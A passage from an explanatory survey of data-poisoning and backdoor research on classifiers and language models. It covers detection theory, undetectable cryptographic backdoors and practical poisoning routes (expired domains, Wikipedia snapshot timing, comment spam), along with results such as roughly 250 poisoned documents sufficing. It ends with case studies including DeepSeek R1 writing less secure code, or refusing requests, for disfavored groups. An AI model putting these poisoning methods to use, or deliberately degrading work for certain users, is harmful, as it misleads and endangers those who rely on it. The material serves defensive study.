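Wang and colleagues then considered a defender who has a suspect network f and a function g known to be correct. To find a backdoor, the defender must find an input on which f and g differ. The researchers proved that deciding whether such an input exists is NP-hard. A method that did this quickly for every possible f would also quickly solve a large family of problems for which no fast method is known.

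The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each offering three conditions, such as "A is true, or B is false, or D is true". A solution is a choice of true or false for every variable that meets at least one condition in each clause. For a puzzle with m clauses, Wang and colleagues build a small network whose inputs stand for the variables, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and whose output is

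f(x) = max(0, number of satisfied clauses − m + 1)

With 100 clauses, a choice that satisfies 99 of them gives 0, and a choice that satisfies all 100 gives 1. Fractional inputs add no new solutions, because rounding them to 0 or 1 never lowers the output. The other network, g, always outputs 0, so the two networks differ on some input exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that a computer-checked proof released in October 2026 refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that 3-SAT needs exponential time. Showing that a problem is NP-hard by reduction from 3-SAT therefore no longer suggests that it takes exponential time, though whether any fast method exists for such problems (P versus NP) is still open.

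NP-hardness concerns the worst case. The networks in this proof encode logic puzzles, and the proof gives no reason to think that training on poisoned data produces anything similar. It also assumes that the defender has a function known to be correct, which he could simply use in place of f. Finally, it requires him to rule out a difference on every input, whereas a real defender would benefit from a method that found most backdoors most of the time.

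Many search methods, including Neural Cleanse, follow gradients, the slopes that show which small change to an input would raise or lower the output. Wang and colleagues also show that such a search can miss a rare region. They describe two networks that each take n numbers between 0 and 1. One always outputs 0, and the other outputs 0 unless the average of the n numbers exceeds a cut-off. Below the cut-off both outputs are constant, so a search that starts there has no slope to follow towards the region where the networks differ.

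The published proof sets the cut-off at 1/2, which is an error because about half of all random inputs have a higher average. A cut-off of 3/4 fixes it. The probability that a random input falls in the region is then at most e^(−n/8) for an input of n numbers, or less than one in 10⁵⁴ when n is 1,000. No user would reach so small a region by accident, so the result fits rare-string triggers better than natural ones, which do harm only if ordinary users sometimes set them off. Wang and colleagues also designed their network to be flat, and did not show that training would produce a flat network.

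### When honest and poisoned data look alike

Jagielski and colleagues proved, under some assumptions, that no defence against subpopulation attacks can protect certain simple learners that decide each case from nearby examples. One is the k-nearest-neighbours classifier, which gives an input the majority label among its k closest training examples. If k is 5, three mislabelled examples that lie closer to the input than the correctly labelled ones are enough to change its label. Inputs elsewhere have other neighbours, so they keep their labels.

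Filtering the data first does not solve the problem, because the honest examples in a region may be the minority there, as they were when TRIM removed them and kept the poison. A rule that uses only the data must treat such a region the same way whichever group is honest, so it will sometimes be wrong. Neural networks have slightly more information to use, because what they learn from other regions can count against the poison.

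Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argued more broadly that without assumptions about the data, nobody can tell a backdoor from a natural feature. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. The resulting classifier was more likely to answer "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. But an untampered data set could plausibly include cats in hats. They then showed that the same effect can arise without tampering. Adding a small tennis ball to a picture can make a classifier trained on the original ImageNet answer "tennis ball", and earlier researchers had found that antlers do the same for "deer" on CIFAR-10.

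This is an argument supported by demonstrations, not a formal impossibility theorem. Its practical value is that it makes a defender state what he is assuming. Khaddaj and colleagues identify the assumptions behind existing defences and how each can fail:

| Assumption | Defences that need it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples separate inside the network | Activation clustering, spectral signatures | An attacker who knows the defence designs poison that does not separate |
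| The trigger is a small change to the input | Neural Cleanse | The attacker uses something larger but natural, such as a hat |
| Poison does not improve accuracy on clean data | Methods that look for examples with no such benefit | The attacker uses correctly labelled poison |
| Features found in many examples are enough for good accuracy | Methods that guarantee resistance to a limited number of poisoned examples | Many useful features occur in only a few examples |

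The last row matters most for dormant poisoning because, as Feldman argued, a model that ignored every small group of examples would learn little about rare subjects.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define strength as

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

where g(k) measures the model's average output on examples with the feature when k training examples contain it. If some other feature were stronger, they argue, it would make a better trigger, so a defender would have no reason to remove the planted one first. Their own illustration shows why this may not help with natural triggers. One more photograph of a rare dog breed quickly improves accuracy on that breed, while one more photograph containing grass changes little. Honest examples of rare subjects can therefore look strong too.

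A defender can resolve the ambiguity by using information from outside the training data. For example, thirty web pages that agree about a medicine may be poison or may be correct, and a defender can find out which by consulting a pharmacology handbook, but only if they think to check that medicine.

### An attacker who trains the model

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, assume a much more powerful attacker. They imagine a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to sell applicants a small change to their details that guarantees approval, without the bank being able to find out.

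Their first construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot feasibly forge one. The company treats part of each application as the message and some inconspicuous digits as a possible signature. It adds a signature checker that changes the classifier's decision when the signature is valid. Finding any input on which the altered classifier differs from the original is as hard as forging a signature. An applicant who has bought one approval still cannot work out how to make another.

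This requires only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptography already depends on them. The guarantee covers only attempts to find an input that triggers the backdoor. A bank that could examine the network's weights might still notice the signature checker, because the construction does not hide it.

Their other construction withstands such an examination. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that fills a network's single hidden layer with random weights and trains only the output layer. The company runs this method faithfully on the bank's data, but draws the random weights from a distribution with a secret pattern. Adding the secret key to any input reverses every feature and therefore the decision. Distinguishing these weights from ordinary random ones would require solving problems about lattices (regular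 grids of points in many dimensions) that underlie much of modern cryptography. A second version, for another kind of network with one hidden layer, relies on the assumed difficulty of a different problem, sparse principal component analysis.

If these assumptions hold, no efficient test, including spectral signatures, can tell whether such a network has a backdoor, even with all its weights and training data. But the proof covers networks with one hidden layer whose random weights never change, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor of this kind would survive training that adjusted those weights. As a remedy, they suggest that the bank could supply the random numbers itself and require a mathematical proof that the company ran the agreed training.

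None of this shows that an attacker can achieve the same by poisoning data. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that data poisoning would not meet their definition of undetectable, because spectral signatures can often expose it.

### Catching the trigger when it arrives

If nobody can tell whether a model has a backdoor, a defender might still recognise the trigger when a user sends it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this as a game:

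1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from an agreed class. Every answer is yes or no.
2. Chance selects a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker produces a corrupted function f* that gives the wrong answer at x* and differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input, or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

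The defender can study the function he receives and try it on other inputs, but he has no honest copy to compare it with. With unlimited computing time, his best chance of winning is 50% or

1 − (a constant) × dε

whichever is larger. Here d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible combination of answers. It measures how flexible the class is.

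To win, the defender uses a standard learning method to predict the function's answer to the suspicious input from its answers to a random sample of inputs. He repeats this with new samples and rejects the input if most predictions disagree with the function's actual answer. With m − 1 examples in each sample, the learning method is wrong at most d/m of the time, so m must be much larger than d. But the sample must also avoid the corrupted inputs, so m must be much smaller than 1/ε. Both conditions can hold only when dε is small. When it is not, the attacker can choose d inputs whose answers are unrelated and change just one, and the defender cannot detect the change from the other answers.

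Rarity helps the defender here, because a smaller corrupted region lets him collect more uncorrupted answers from the model itself. But the more flexible the model, the rarer the region must be for the guarantee to apply, and large networks are extremely flexible. If a language model had a VC dimension of 10 billion, far fewer than one query in 10 billion would have to fall in the region. The invented medicine from the first section received one query in 10 million, so the guarantee would not cover it.

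The random choice of trigger is essential because, as Christiano and colleagues explain, an attacker who could choose the trigger would find it too easy to insert an undetectable backdoor. Their guarantee is an average over triggers, so it may not hold for the topic a poisoner picks.

They also considered defenders with realistic computing time. If a class of functions is efficiently learnable, it is also efficiently defendable. For some classes, defence is easier than learning. Their example is small decision trees, where the defender can check an input in the time it takes to run the tree once, provided all inputs are equally likely. But for general programs of moderate size, under certain cryptographic assumptions, an attacker who writes the function himself, like the bank's supplier, can scramble the program so that it still works but its code does not reveal which answer he altered.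 No efficient defender will notice the change.

### An attacker who only supplies data

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that poisoned data cannot hide a trigger as well as these cryptographic constructions do if information about the trigger enters training only through the labels on the poisoned examples. Kaneko uses "label" to mean whether an example should set off the planted behaviour.

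In the proof, an attacker runs an ordinary training procedure on a set of labelled examples and obtains a model that behaves badly on triggered inputs, including new ones, and normally on others. Anyone with a similar set of the same size can run the same procedure and get a model that recognises the trigger about as well as the attacker's does. So poisoning can install only those trigger rules that a defender could also learn from the same number of similar examples.

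Kaneko tested both halves of this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's models separated new triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. Under a hard rule based on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both sides' models stayed at about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had learned 82% to 87% of their own training examples but could not apply the rule to new ones.

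The same was true of published attacks that use sentence structure, writing style or word statistics as triggers. The defender's accuracy was within about two percentage points of the attacker's in all three. These attacks can evade particular detectors, but that does not make their triggers hard to learn.

The theorem does not cover an attacker who tampers with the weights or random numbers, or who designs the training inputs around a secret key. More importantly for dormant poisoning, it assumes the defender has labelled examples of the trigger from the start. Kaneko states that a sparse trigger can make these examples hard to obtain. For the invented medicine, collecting 100 relevant questions at random would take about a billion prompts, and the defender would still have to notice that the answers were wrong. A defender who had done both could probably work out that the trigger was a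 medicine without the theorem.

In one experiment the defender did not have the true labels. He used an existing search method to propose likely triggers, then labelled them by checking how the poisoned model responded. When the trigger was one or two inserted strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. When the trigger required three to eight strings together, he typically needed about three times as many examples, and with ten strings most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

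### What clean data makes possible

Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, gave the defender a set of training data that he knows to be clean. Such a set supplies the outside information that Khaddaj and colleagues had found missing. Their test, for an input x, works as follows:

1. Train one network on the clean data and another on the suspect data.
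2. For each possible label, ask each network how many reference examples fit their own labels as badly as x fits this one, or worse. The share of such examples is the label's p-value.
3. Call a label plausible for a network if its p-value is above a threshold ε.
4. Flag x if no label is plausible for both networks.

If the two data sets were independent samples with no tampering, the networks would share no plausible label at most 1 − (1 − ε)² of the time, or just under 10% for a threshold ε of 0.05. But an effective attack always produces this disagreement on triggered inputs. The result holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power.

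The theorem is less surprising than its title suggests, because most of the work is in the definition of "effective". Esfandiari and colleagues call an attack effective when the planted label was implausible for the clean network and is the only plausible one for the poisoned network. A disagreement then follows almost immediately. The experiments are better evidence that the test is useful. These are the results on CIFAR-10 with a small patch as the trigger and a threshold of 0.05:

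| Poison rate | Attack success rate | Triggered images missed | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002% | 69.0% | 48.0% | 0.4% |
| 0.01% | 97.6% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 100.0% | 1.4% | 1.6% |

The test was less reliable on traffic signs. At a poison rate of 0.01%, the attack succeeded 87.8% of the time and the test missed 27.5% of triggered images. The test also caught most cases of Witches' Brew, an attack that makes faint changes to training images so that the network misclassifies one chosen, unaltered picture. That attack worked in 35 of 100 trials. The test missed 9% of the poisoned cases and raised false alarms in 3% of the clean ones.

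The proof applies to classifiers with a fixed list of labels and to attacks that alter existing examples, not to language models or to attackers who add new documents. Nobody knows how much clean data the test needs. The test also judges one input at a time, so a defender who never receives a triggered input learns nothing from it. The defender could run it on every live query, but at a false-alarm rate of 0.8%, a service with a billion queries a day would flag about 8 million harmless ones along with the hundred or so about the invented medicine.

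The theorem may also fail to cover attacks on rare subjects, because an attack meets the definition of effective only if the planted label is implausible under the clean network. If the clean data contain nothing about a medicine, a false dose may be as plausible under that network as the correct one. The theorem then doesn't apply to an attack that plants the false dose, even though every patient who asks the poisoned network about the medicine is given that dose.

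## 2023 to 2025: how few documents corrupt a rare concept

In most research on poisoning, the attacker has already placed false examples in the training data. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers measured how hard it is for an outsider to do that, and how much poisoned data it takes to change a large model's behaviour. Placing the examples was easier, and fewer were needed, than most people had assumed. The best-known result is that about 250 documents are enough, whatever the size of the model. But that experiment used a trigger that never appears in clean text. The result may not carry over to false claims about a real subject, because the training data also contains true claims about it.

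### How outsiders reach the training data

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues found two ways for an outsider to put chosen material into well-known datasets (*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, 2023).

One way to poison a dataset is to buy expired domain names. Publishers of large image datasets usually release a list of web addresses with captions, because sharing the images would be expensive and legally awkward. Everyone who uses the list has to download the images, sometimes years later, when some of the domains have expired. Whoever buys an expired domain chooses which images it supplies. In LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images, 0.71% of the images were on expired domains. For less than $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of any dataset in the study.

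The researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset, returned only error messages, and counted the visitors. Over six months they saw more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on it. Their attempts to make the model misclassify one chosen picture succeeded 60% of the time, and their attempts to make a safety filter treat a chosen picture as obscene succeeded more than 90% of the time. They could not change the captions, so they replaced images whose captions already suited the attack. Poisoned images therefore made up a much larger share of the images with those captions than of the whole dataset.

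The other way exploits the timing of Wikipedia's snapshots. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but developers train on complete copies of the encyclopedia that Wikipedia makes twice a month. The copying follows a predictable order, so a bad edit made shortly before an article is copied stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer removes it minutes later. From 18 months of edit records, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get bad edits into 6.5% of English articles, though Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing would probably keep the actual share much lower. Most of the other languages they examined were more exposed, with a median of 8.2%.

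They proposed a countermeasure for each attack. The publisher of a list can include a cryptographic hash of every image, a short code that changes if the image does, so that users can discard altered images. Six datasets have adopted this, but it also discards many harmless images. Of 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, mostly because websites had resized or re-encoded the rest. For Wikipedia, they suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. By their figures, a day's delay would catch about 90% of the bad edits that editors eventually undo, compared with 50% for a five-minute delay.

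Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used the expired-domain attack. They also had no good defence for general web crawls, which have neither a trusted original copy nor moderators. They mention trusting only what many websites repeat, but for an obscure subject this would also discard much of the legitimate material.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, used stored copies of web pages to study whether attackers could poison those general crawls by posting public comments. A comment gets into the training data only if the page accepts comments (3.4% of pages did), the program that extracts the text keeps it (71.9%), and the page passes the quality filters (5.5%). Multiplying these gives a 0.13% chance for a page picked at random, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents,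 which is feasible with automated posting. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed poison that looked like gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims.

### Concept sparsity

Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, explained why such small amounts of poison can matter. They studied models that generate images from text. Even a huge dataset contains relatively little about any one concept, which they called "concept sparsity". They put the usual number of images per concept in the thousands. In the 1 million images they used to train one model, the average concept they attacked had 2,260 related images. The numbers were larger in LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million captioned images, where 92% of nouns appeared in fewer than 240,000 captions each. The word "alien" appeared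 in about 52,000, which is less than 0.01% of the collection.

The researchers' simple attack paired captions about one thing with pictures of another, such as "dog" with pictures of cats. They tried it on 121 objects and art styles. In the model trained on 1 million images, human raters judged 82% of the pictures wrong after 500 mismatched pairs and 98% wrong after 1,000. The researchers also attacked three finished models while updating them with 100,000 new images. These models had already seen an average of 986,000 images related to each concept, but 750 pairs still achieved 85% success and 1,000 pairs more than 90%.

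Those older images offered less protection than you would expect from their number, because the model was no longer training on them. If the 100,000 new images had the same mix of subjects as the old ones, about 160 would have been related to the average target, and the poison would have outnumbered those 160 several times over.

Mismatched captions are easy to filter out, so Nightshade, the optimised attack, uses pictures that appear to match their captions. Faint changes to a picture of a dog, for example, make the model's internal representation of it resemble that of a cat. The attack succeeded 70% to 80% of the time with about 50 such pictures, and more than 84% of the time with 200. A filter that removed images with unusually high training error caught 47% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones, but enough poison remained for the attack to work.

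The researchers intended Nightshade to protect artists whose work companies use without permission. They released it as a free program, and people downloaded it 250,000 times in the first five days.

Poisoning one concept also damaged its neighbours. Shan and colleagues measured how far other concepts lay from the target in the model's internal representation of text, and how often it drew them wrongly:

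| Distance from the poisoned concept | Concepts in this range | Wrong with 100 poisoned images | Wrong with 200 | Wrong with 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the target itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| More than 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

The last row shows no real damage, since clean models also made errors up to 8% of the time. But a model with a poisoned "dog" also failed on "puppy" and "husky". This makes the attack harder to hide, because users encounter the corruption more often than they mention the target, and extra poison spreads it further. When the researchers attacked 250 concepts in one model with 100 images each, the quality of all its pictures fell sharply.

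### A near-constant number of documents

Earlier experiments on language models usually poisoned a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. This made large models look safe, because they train on more text, and 0.1% of it is more than most attackers could supply. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fixed the number of poisoned documents instead.

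The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training data was about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, but some of the smaller models were trained on half or twice as much, so training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each set and ran every combination three times.

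Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then a rare string, then several hundred random tokens. The model was supposed to learn to produce gibberish after the string and to write normally otherwise. The researchers measured the perplexity (unpredictability) of the model's output with and without the string, and counted an attack as successful if the string raised perplexity by more than 50.

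The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 or 500 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. Poisoning 0.1% of the largest model's training text, the older benchmark, would have taken about 155,000 such documents.

The team then varied the conditions in experiments that needed less computing power. They took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a point halfway through its original training and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates, even though poison rates ranged from 0.1% to 5%. Starting from earlier or later points in training also made little difference. Models needed more poisoned examples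 when many of them fell in the same batch, the group of examples a model reads between two adjustments of its parameters. Souly and colleagues suggest that the attack's success may depend on the number of adjustments involving poison. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. A poisoned Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the clean one on standard tests.

They found much the same when they poisoned fine-tuning, the training that adapts a finished model to a task. They taught Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. In a version of the language-switching test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave more than 80% success at every dataset size. For k poisoned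 examples in a dataset of n, the researchers fitted the formula

attack success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9ᵏ)

According to this formula, an attacker needs only about five more poisoned examples when the dataset grows from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters, had a much larger effect. Reducing it to a sixteenth of its original value raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

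Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple behaviours and caution that more complex ones, such as agents taking harmful actions in particular situations, might need more data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) has since tested such agents at poison rates of 0.1% and below.

### What 250 documents amount to

Suppose an attacker adds 250 false documents about a medicine to a training set of 100 million documents. The false documents make up 0.00025% of the set. If the set has 500 honest documents about that medicine, a third of all its documents about the medicine are false. If the medicine is well known and has 500,000 honest documents, only 0.05% are false.

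Even combined with this, the result of Souly and colleagues does not show that 250 documents would corrupt either medicine. Their trigger was a meaningless string that appeared in no clean document, so the clean data contained no examples of what should normally follow it. As the calculation for classifiers suggested, only clean examples in the same region counteract poison, so training on 20 times as much unrelated text did not weaken it. Every training document containing the trigger was poisoned for all 72 models, even though the overall poison rate varied greatly between them.

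The fine-tuning experiments didn't vary that share either. For every poisoned example, in which the model obeyed a harmful request with the trigger, the researchers included one clean example in which it refused a harmful request without the trigger. All the additional clean data concerned harmless requests. The near-constant number of poisoned examples needed is therefore good evidence that a large amount of unrelated text does not weaken a backdoor, but it doesn't show how much poison would outweigh honest text on the same subject.

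The number of poisoned documents still matters, since 100 failed even when nothing in the training data contradicted them. A model apparently has to be trained on a new pattern a certain number of times before learning it.

### Count or share

The amount of competing clean data clearly mattered in the experiments that varied it. When Shan and colleagues added clean images related to a target concept, the number of poisoned images needed for 90% success rose in proportion, averaging about 2% of the related clean images. The figure is low because they had optimised each poisoned image for maximum effect. Jagielski and colleagues had earlier used ordinary mislabelled images and needed about one poisoned example for every clean one in the target subpopulation. For film reviews, they needed about two. The share of poison also mattered in Phantom Transfer, a later attack.

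In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) gave four language models further training on statements about 52 facts the models had already learned, such as which animal runs fastest, and varied the share of statements that were false. When 10% were false, the models gave the false answer in 5% to 9% of cases. At 50% they gave it in 27% to 33% of cases, and at 90% or more in over 55%. The abstract reports "over 55%" for the whole range from 50% upwards, but the detailed results do not support this at the lower end. All the runs were the same length, so a higher share also meant more false statements, and the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the share from that of the number. Still, it shows that repeated false statements have much less effect when true ones accompany them.

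The apparent counter-evidence in *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) comes from further training, where the false statements came last. Tian and Rizoiu gave eight language models further training that included 1,000 statements naming a false capital for each of several countries. Afterwards, the models rated the false capital as more likely than the true one in 95.8% to 100% of direct tests, even though they must have read the true one a great many times in pretraining. With 500 statements, two small models still rated the true capital as more likely in 15 of 33 cases each. None of the statements added about those countries gave the true capital. As with the updated image models of Shan and colleagues, the accurate evidence appeared only in earlier training, so it no longer corrected the parameters. Poison in pretraining lacks this advantage if accurate documents on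 the same subject keep arriving alongside it.

The poisoning also affected the models' answers to indirect questions less than the direct tests suggested. Tian and Rizoiu asked each model yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities, and used a fixed rule to pick one of eight cities from its answers. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often for poisoned models than for models trained on true statements. How much poison an attacker needs therefore depends on whether the aim is to make a model state a falsehood or to change a decision based on its answers.

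Graf and colleagues provide an intermediate case. They poisoned pretraining with text that favoured one real company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. Unpoisoned models had no strong preference, choosing the attacker's favourite between 52% and 55% of the time. Each model read about 40 tokens per parameter, so we can compare models that read similar amounts of poison at very different poison rates:

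| Parameters | Training tokens | Poison rate | Poisoned tokens | Shift towards the favoured company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 2.6 billion | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 28 billion | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 points |
| 150 million | 6 billion | 0.01% | 600,000 | 16.0 points |
| 1.3 billion | 52 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 points |

The first two rows show similar effects from similar amounts of poison, although the poison rate differs by a factor of ten. This is what we would expect if the effect depended on the number of poisoned documents. The last two rows fit this pattern less well. Model size also differs within each pair, and larger models may learn more from each example. Even so, these results suggest that the number of poisoned documents can be a fair guide to the effect when the poison concerns real names, provided that the model has not already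 learned something firmly that contradicts it.

If the outcome of interest is general damage instead of a backdoor, the poison rate is the more natural measure. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models with various rates ε of corrupted text and measured the relative increase Δ in their perplexity on clean text. It approximately followed a power law,

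Δ ≈ Cεᵃ

where C and a changed with the model's size and the length of training. They did not test a targeted backdoor, so their result does not contradict that of Souly and colleagues. Corrupted text spread across all subjects competes with clean text everywhere, whereas a backdoor competes only with what the model learns about its trigger.

These findings suggest a rough rule with two conditions. The attacker needs enough documents for the model to learn the pattern at all, a threshold that lay between 100 and 250 in Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs. He also needs enough to outweigh the honest documents on the subject. If m is the number of honest documents and c is the number of poisoned ones needed for each of them, he needs about

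250 or c × m, whichever is larger

The three values of c below come from the optimised images of Shan and colleagues and from the mislabelled images and film reviews of Jagielski and colleagues:

| Honest documents on the medicine | c = 0.02 | c = 1 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 500,000 | 10,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |

No experiment described here has measured c for false claims in the pretraining of a language model. Measuring it would require fixing the number of poisoned documents on a subject and varying the number of honest ones. The values borrowed from image models and small classifiers may be far from the true ones. If they are roughly right, the estimate of 250 documents is too low by a factor of at most four for the rare medicine and by a factor of 40 to 4,000 for the well-known one.

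## 2023 to 2026: hidden faults found in models in public use

By early December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed a case of someone deliberately planting a dormant fault in a deployed model by poisoning its training data. But researchers had found faults in public models that resemble dormant poison, and some lasted for years. The clearest cases were accidents. A network of Russian propaganda sites probably aims to corrupt chatbots, and its false claims have appeared in their answers, but training is not the main reason.

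Many chatbots search the web before they answer and add the pages they find to the prompt. A bad page can then produce a wrong answer even if the model learned nothing false. The developer can fix this by blocking the site. Corruption learned in training is in the model's parameters, so it remains when the search is switched off.

### Words the models had hardly seen

A language model divides text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary that developers build before training. A string that is common in the text used to build the vocabulary may get its own token, but if it hardly appears in the training text, the model learns almost nothing about that token. Land and Bartolo, in *Fishing for Magikarp*, attribute "glitch tokens", which can trigger strange behaviour, to this mismatch.

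In January 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were grouping the vectors that represent tokens inside two language models when they noticed that the same odd strings kept appearing near the centre of the whole vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (*SolidGoldMagikarp II*, 2023). When they put these strings into prompts, OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 malfunctioned. Their *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023) reports that the models' responses included insults directed at Watkins.

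GPT-2 had been public since 2019 and anyone could download it, yet this fault went unreported for nearly four years. ChatGPT seemed to be fixed by 14 February 2023, soon after the report, though an older OpenAI model still misbehaved.

Glitch tokens are easy to find once a tester knows they exist, because the vocabulary is a finite list. The tester asks the model to repeat each entry and notes the failures. Willison (2025), in *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, describes such a check on two models with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. One of them treated the token "Nameeee" as an emoji or a mathematical expression. The same approach soon takes a lot of computation if a trigger consists of several tokens, since GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 2.5 billion ordered pairs.

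Nobody poisoned these models. The fault came from a lack of training on certain inputs, whereas poison supplies training of the wrong sort.

### A technique that does not exist

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is a nonsense phrase; the standard laboratory technique is scanning electron microscopy. According to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, a Russian chemist spotted the phrase in a scientific article and, in November 2022, left a comment under a pseudonym on PubPeer, a forum for criticising published research. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer in Kazakhstan, then searched for the phrase and found it in several more articles.

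Magazinov suggested that the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" came from a faulty digital copy of a 1959 article printed in two columns. "Vegetative" stood in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right, and software may have read straight across the gap. This explanation is plausible but unproven. A bad scan does not explain why most of the later articles had authors from Iran, so a translation error may also have played a part.

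Researchers at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) then looked for the phrase in language models and found that GPT-3 produced it but older models did not, according to Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real*. They concluded that it had probably entered through Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages that many developers use for training. It also appeared in Claude 3.5, a later model from Anthropic. The QUT team published its findings in 2025, about five years after GPT-3's release. Gizmodo reported that the researchers call such errors "digital fossils" and consider them "nearly impossible to remove".

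This fault most resembles a working natural trigger of any found so far. A false term entered the training data on a narrow subject, and almost nothing contradicted it, because scientists don't normally write articles to say that a technique doesn't exist. People writing about microscopy were the most likely to encounter it. The fault was discovered because a chemist recognised the mistake in print, not through testing the models. Until then, nobody knew what to ask them.

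### Insecure code for politically sensitive customers

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. The security company CrowdStrike tested whether R1 wrote worse code for customers the Chinese government might dislike. The press began covering the results in September, according to OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025). CrowdStrike published the full method in November in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025).

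CrowdStrike's researchers wrote 50 coding tasks. Before each one, they told the model whom it was working for, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. They used 121 versions of this instruction and ran every combination five times, which gave 30,250 answers. A second language model graded the security of the code. It was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code, based on 85 answers that a human also graded. The researchers downloaded the model and ran it without the filters in DeepSeek's app, so the behaviour they measured came from the model's parameters.

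R1's answers contained vulnerable code 19% of the time when the instruction named no customer, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. This is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43%, though CrowdStrike calls it "almost 50%". The researchers also report significantly less secure code when the instruction mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. R1 refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the code in detail.

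The Tibet figure alone is weak evidence. Each version of the instruction produced 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable programs, where the usual rate would have given about 48. A difference this large would arise by chance in roughly 3% of comparisons, or three or four of the 120 possible between the baseline and the other versions. The overall pattern is more convincing, because the words that had an effect were ones the Chinese authorities consider sensitive. A smaller model trained on R1's answers showed the same biases, often more strongly.

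In a follow-up test, the researchers asked for a complete web application for a Uyghur group. R1 built one with a sign-up form and an administrator's page, but anyone could open that page without logging in. The researchers repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. The website R1 built for a football fan club had milder flaws.

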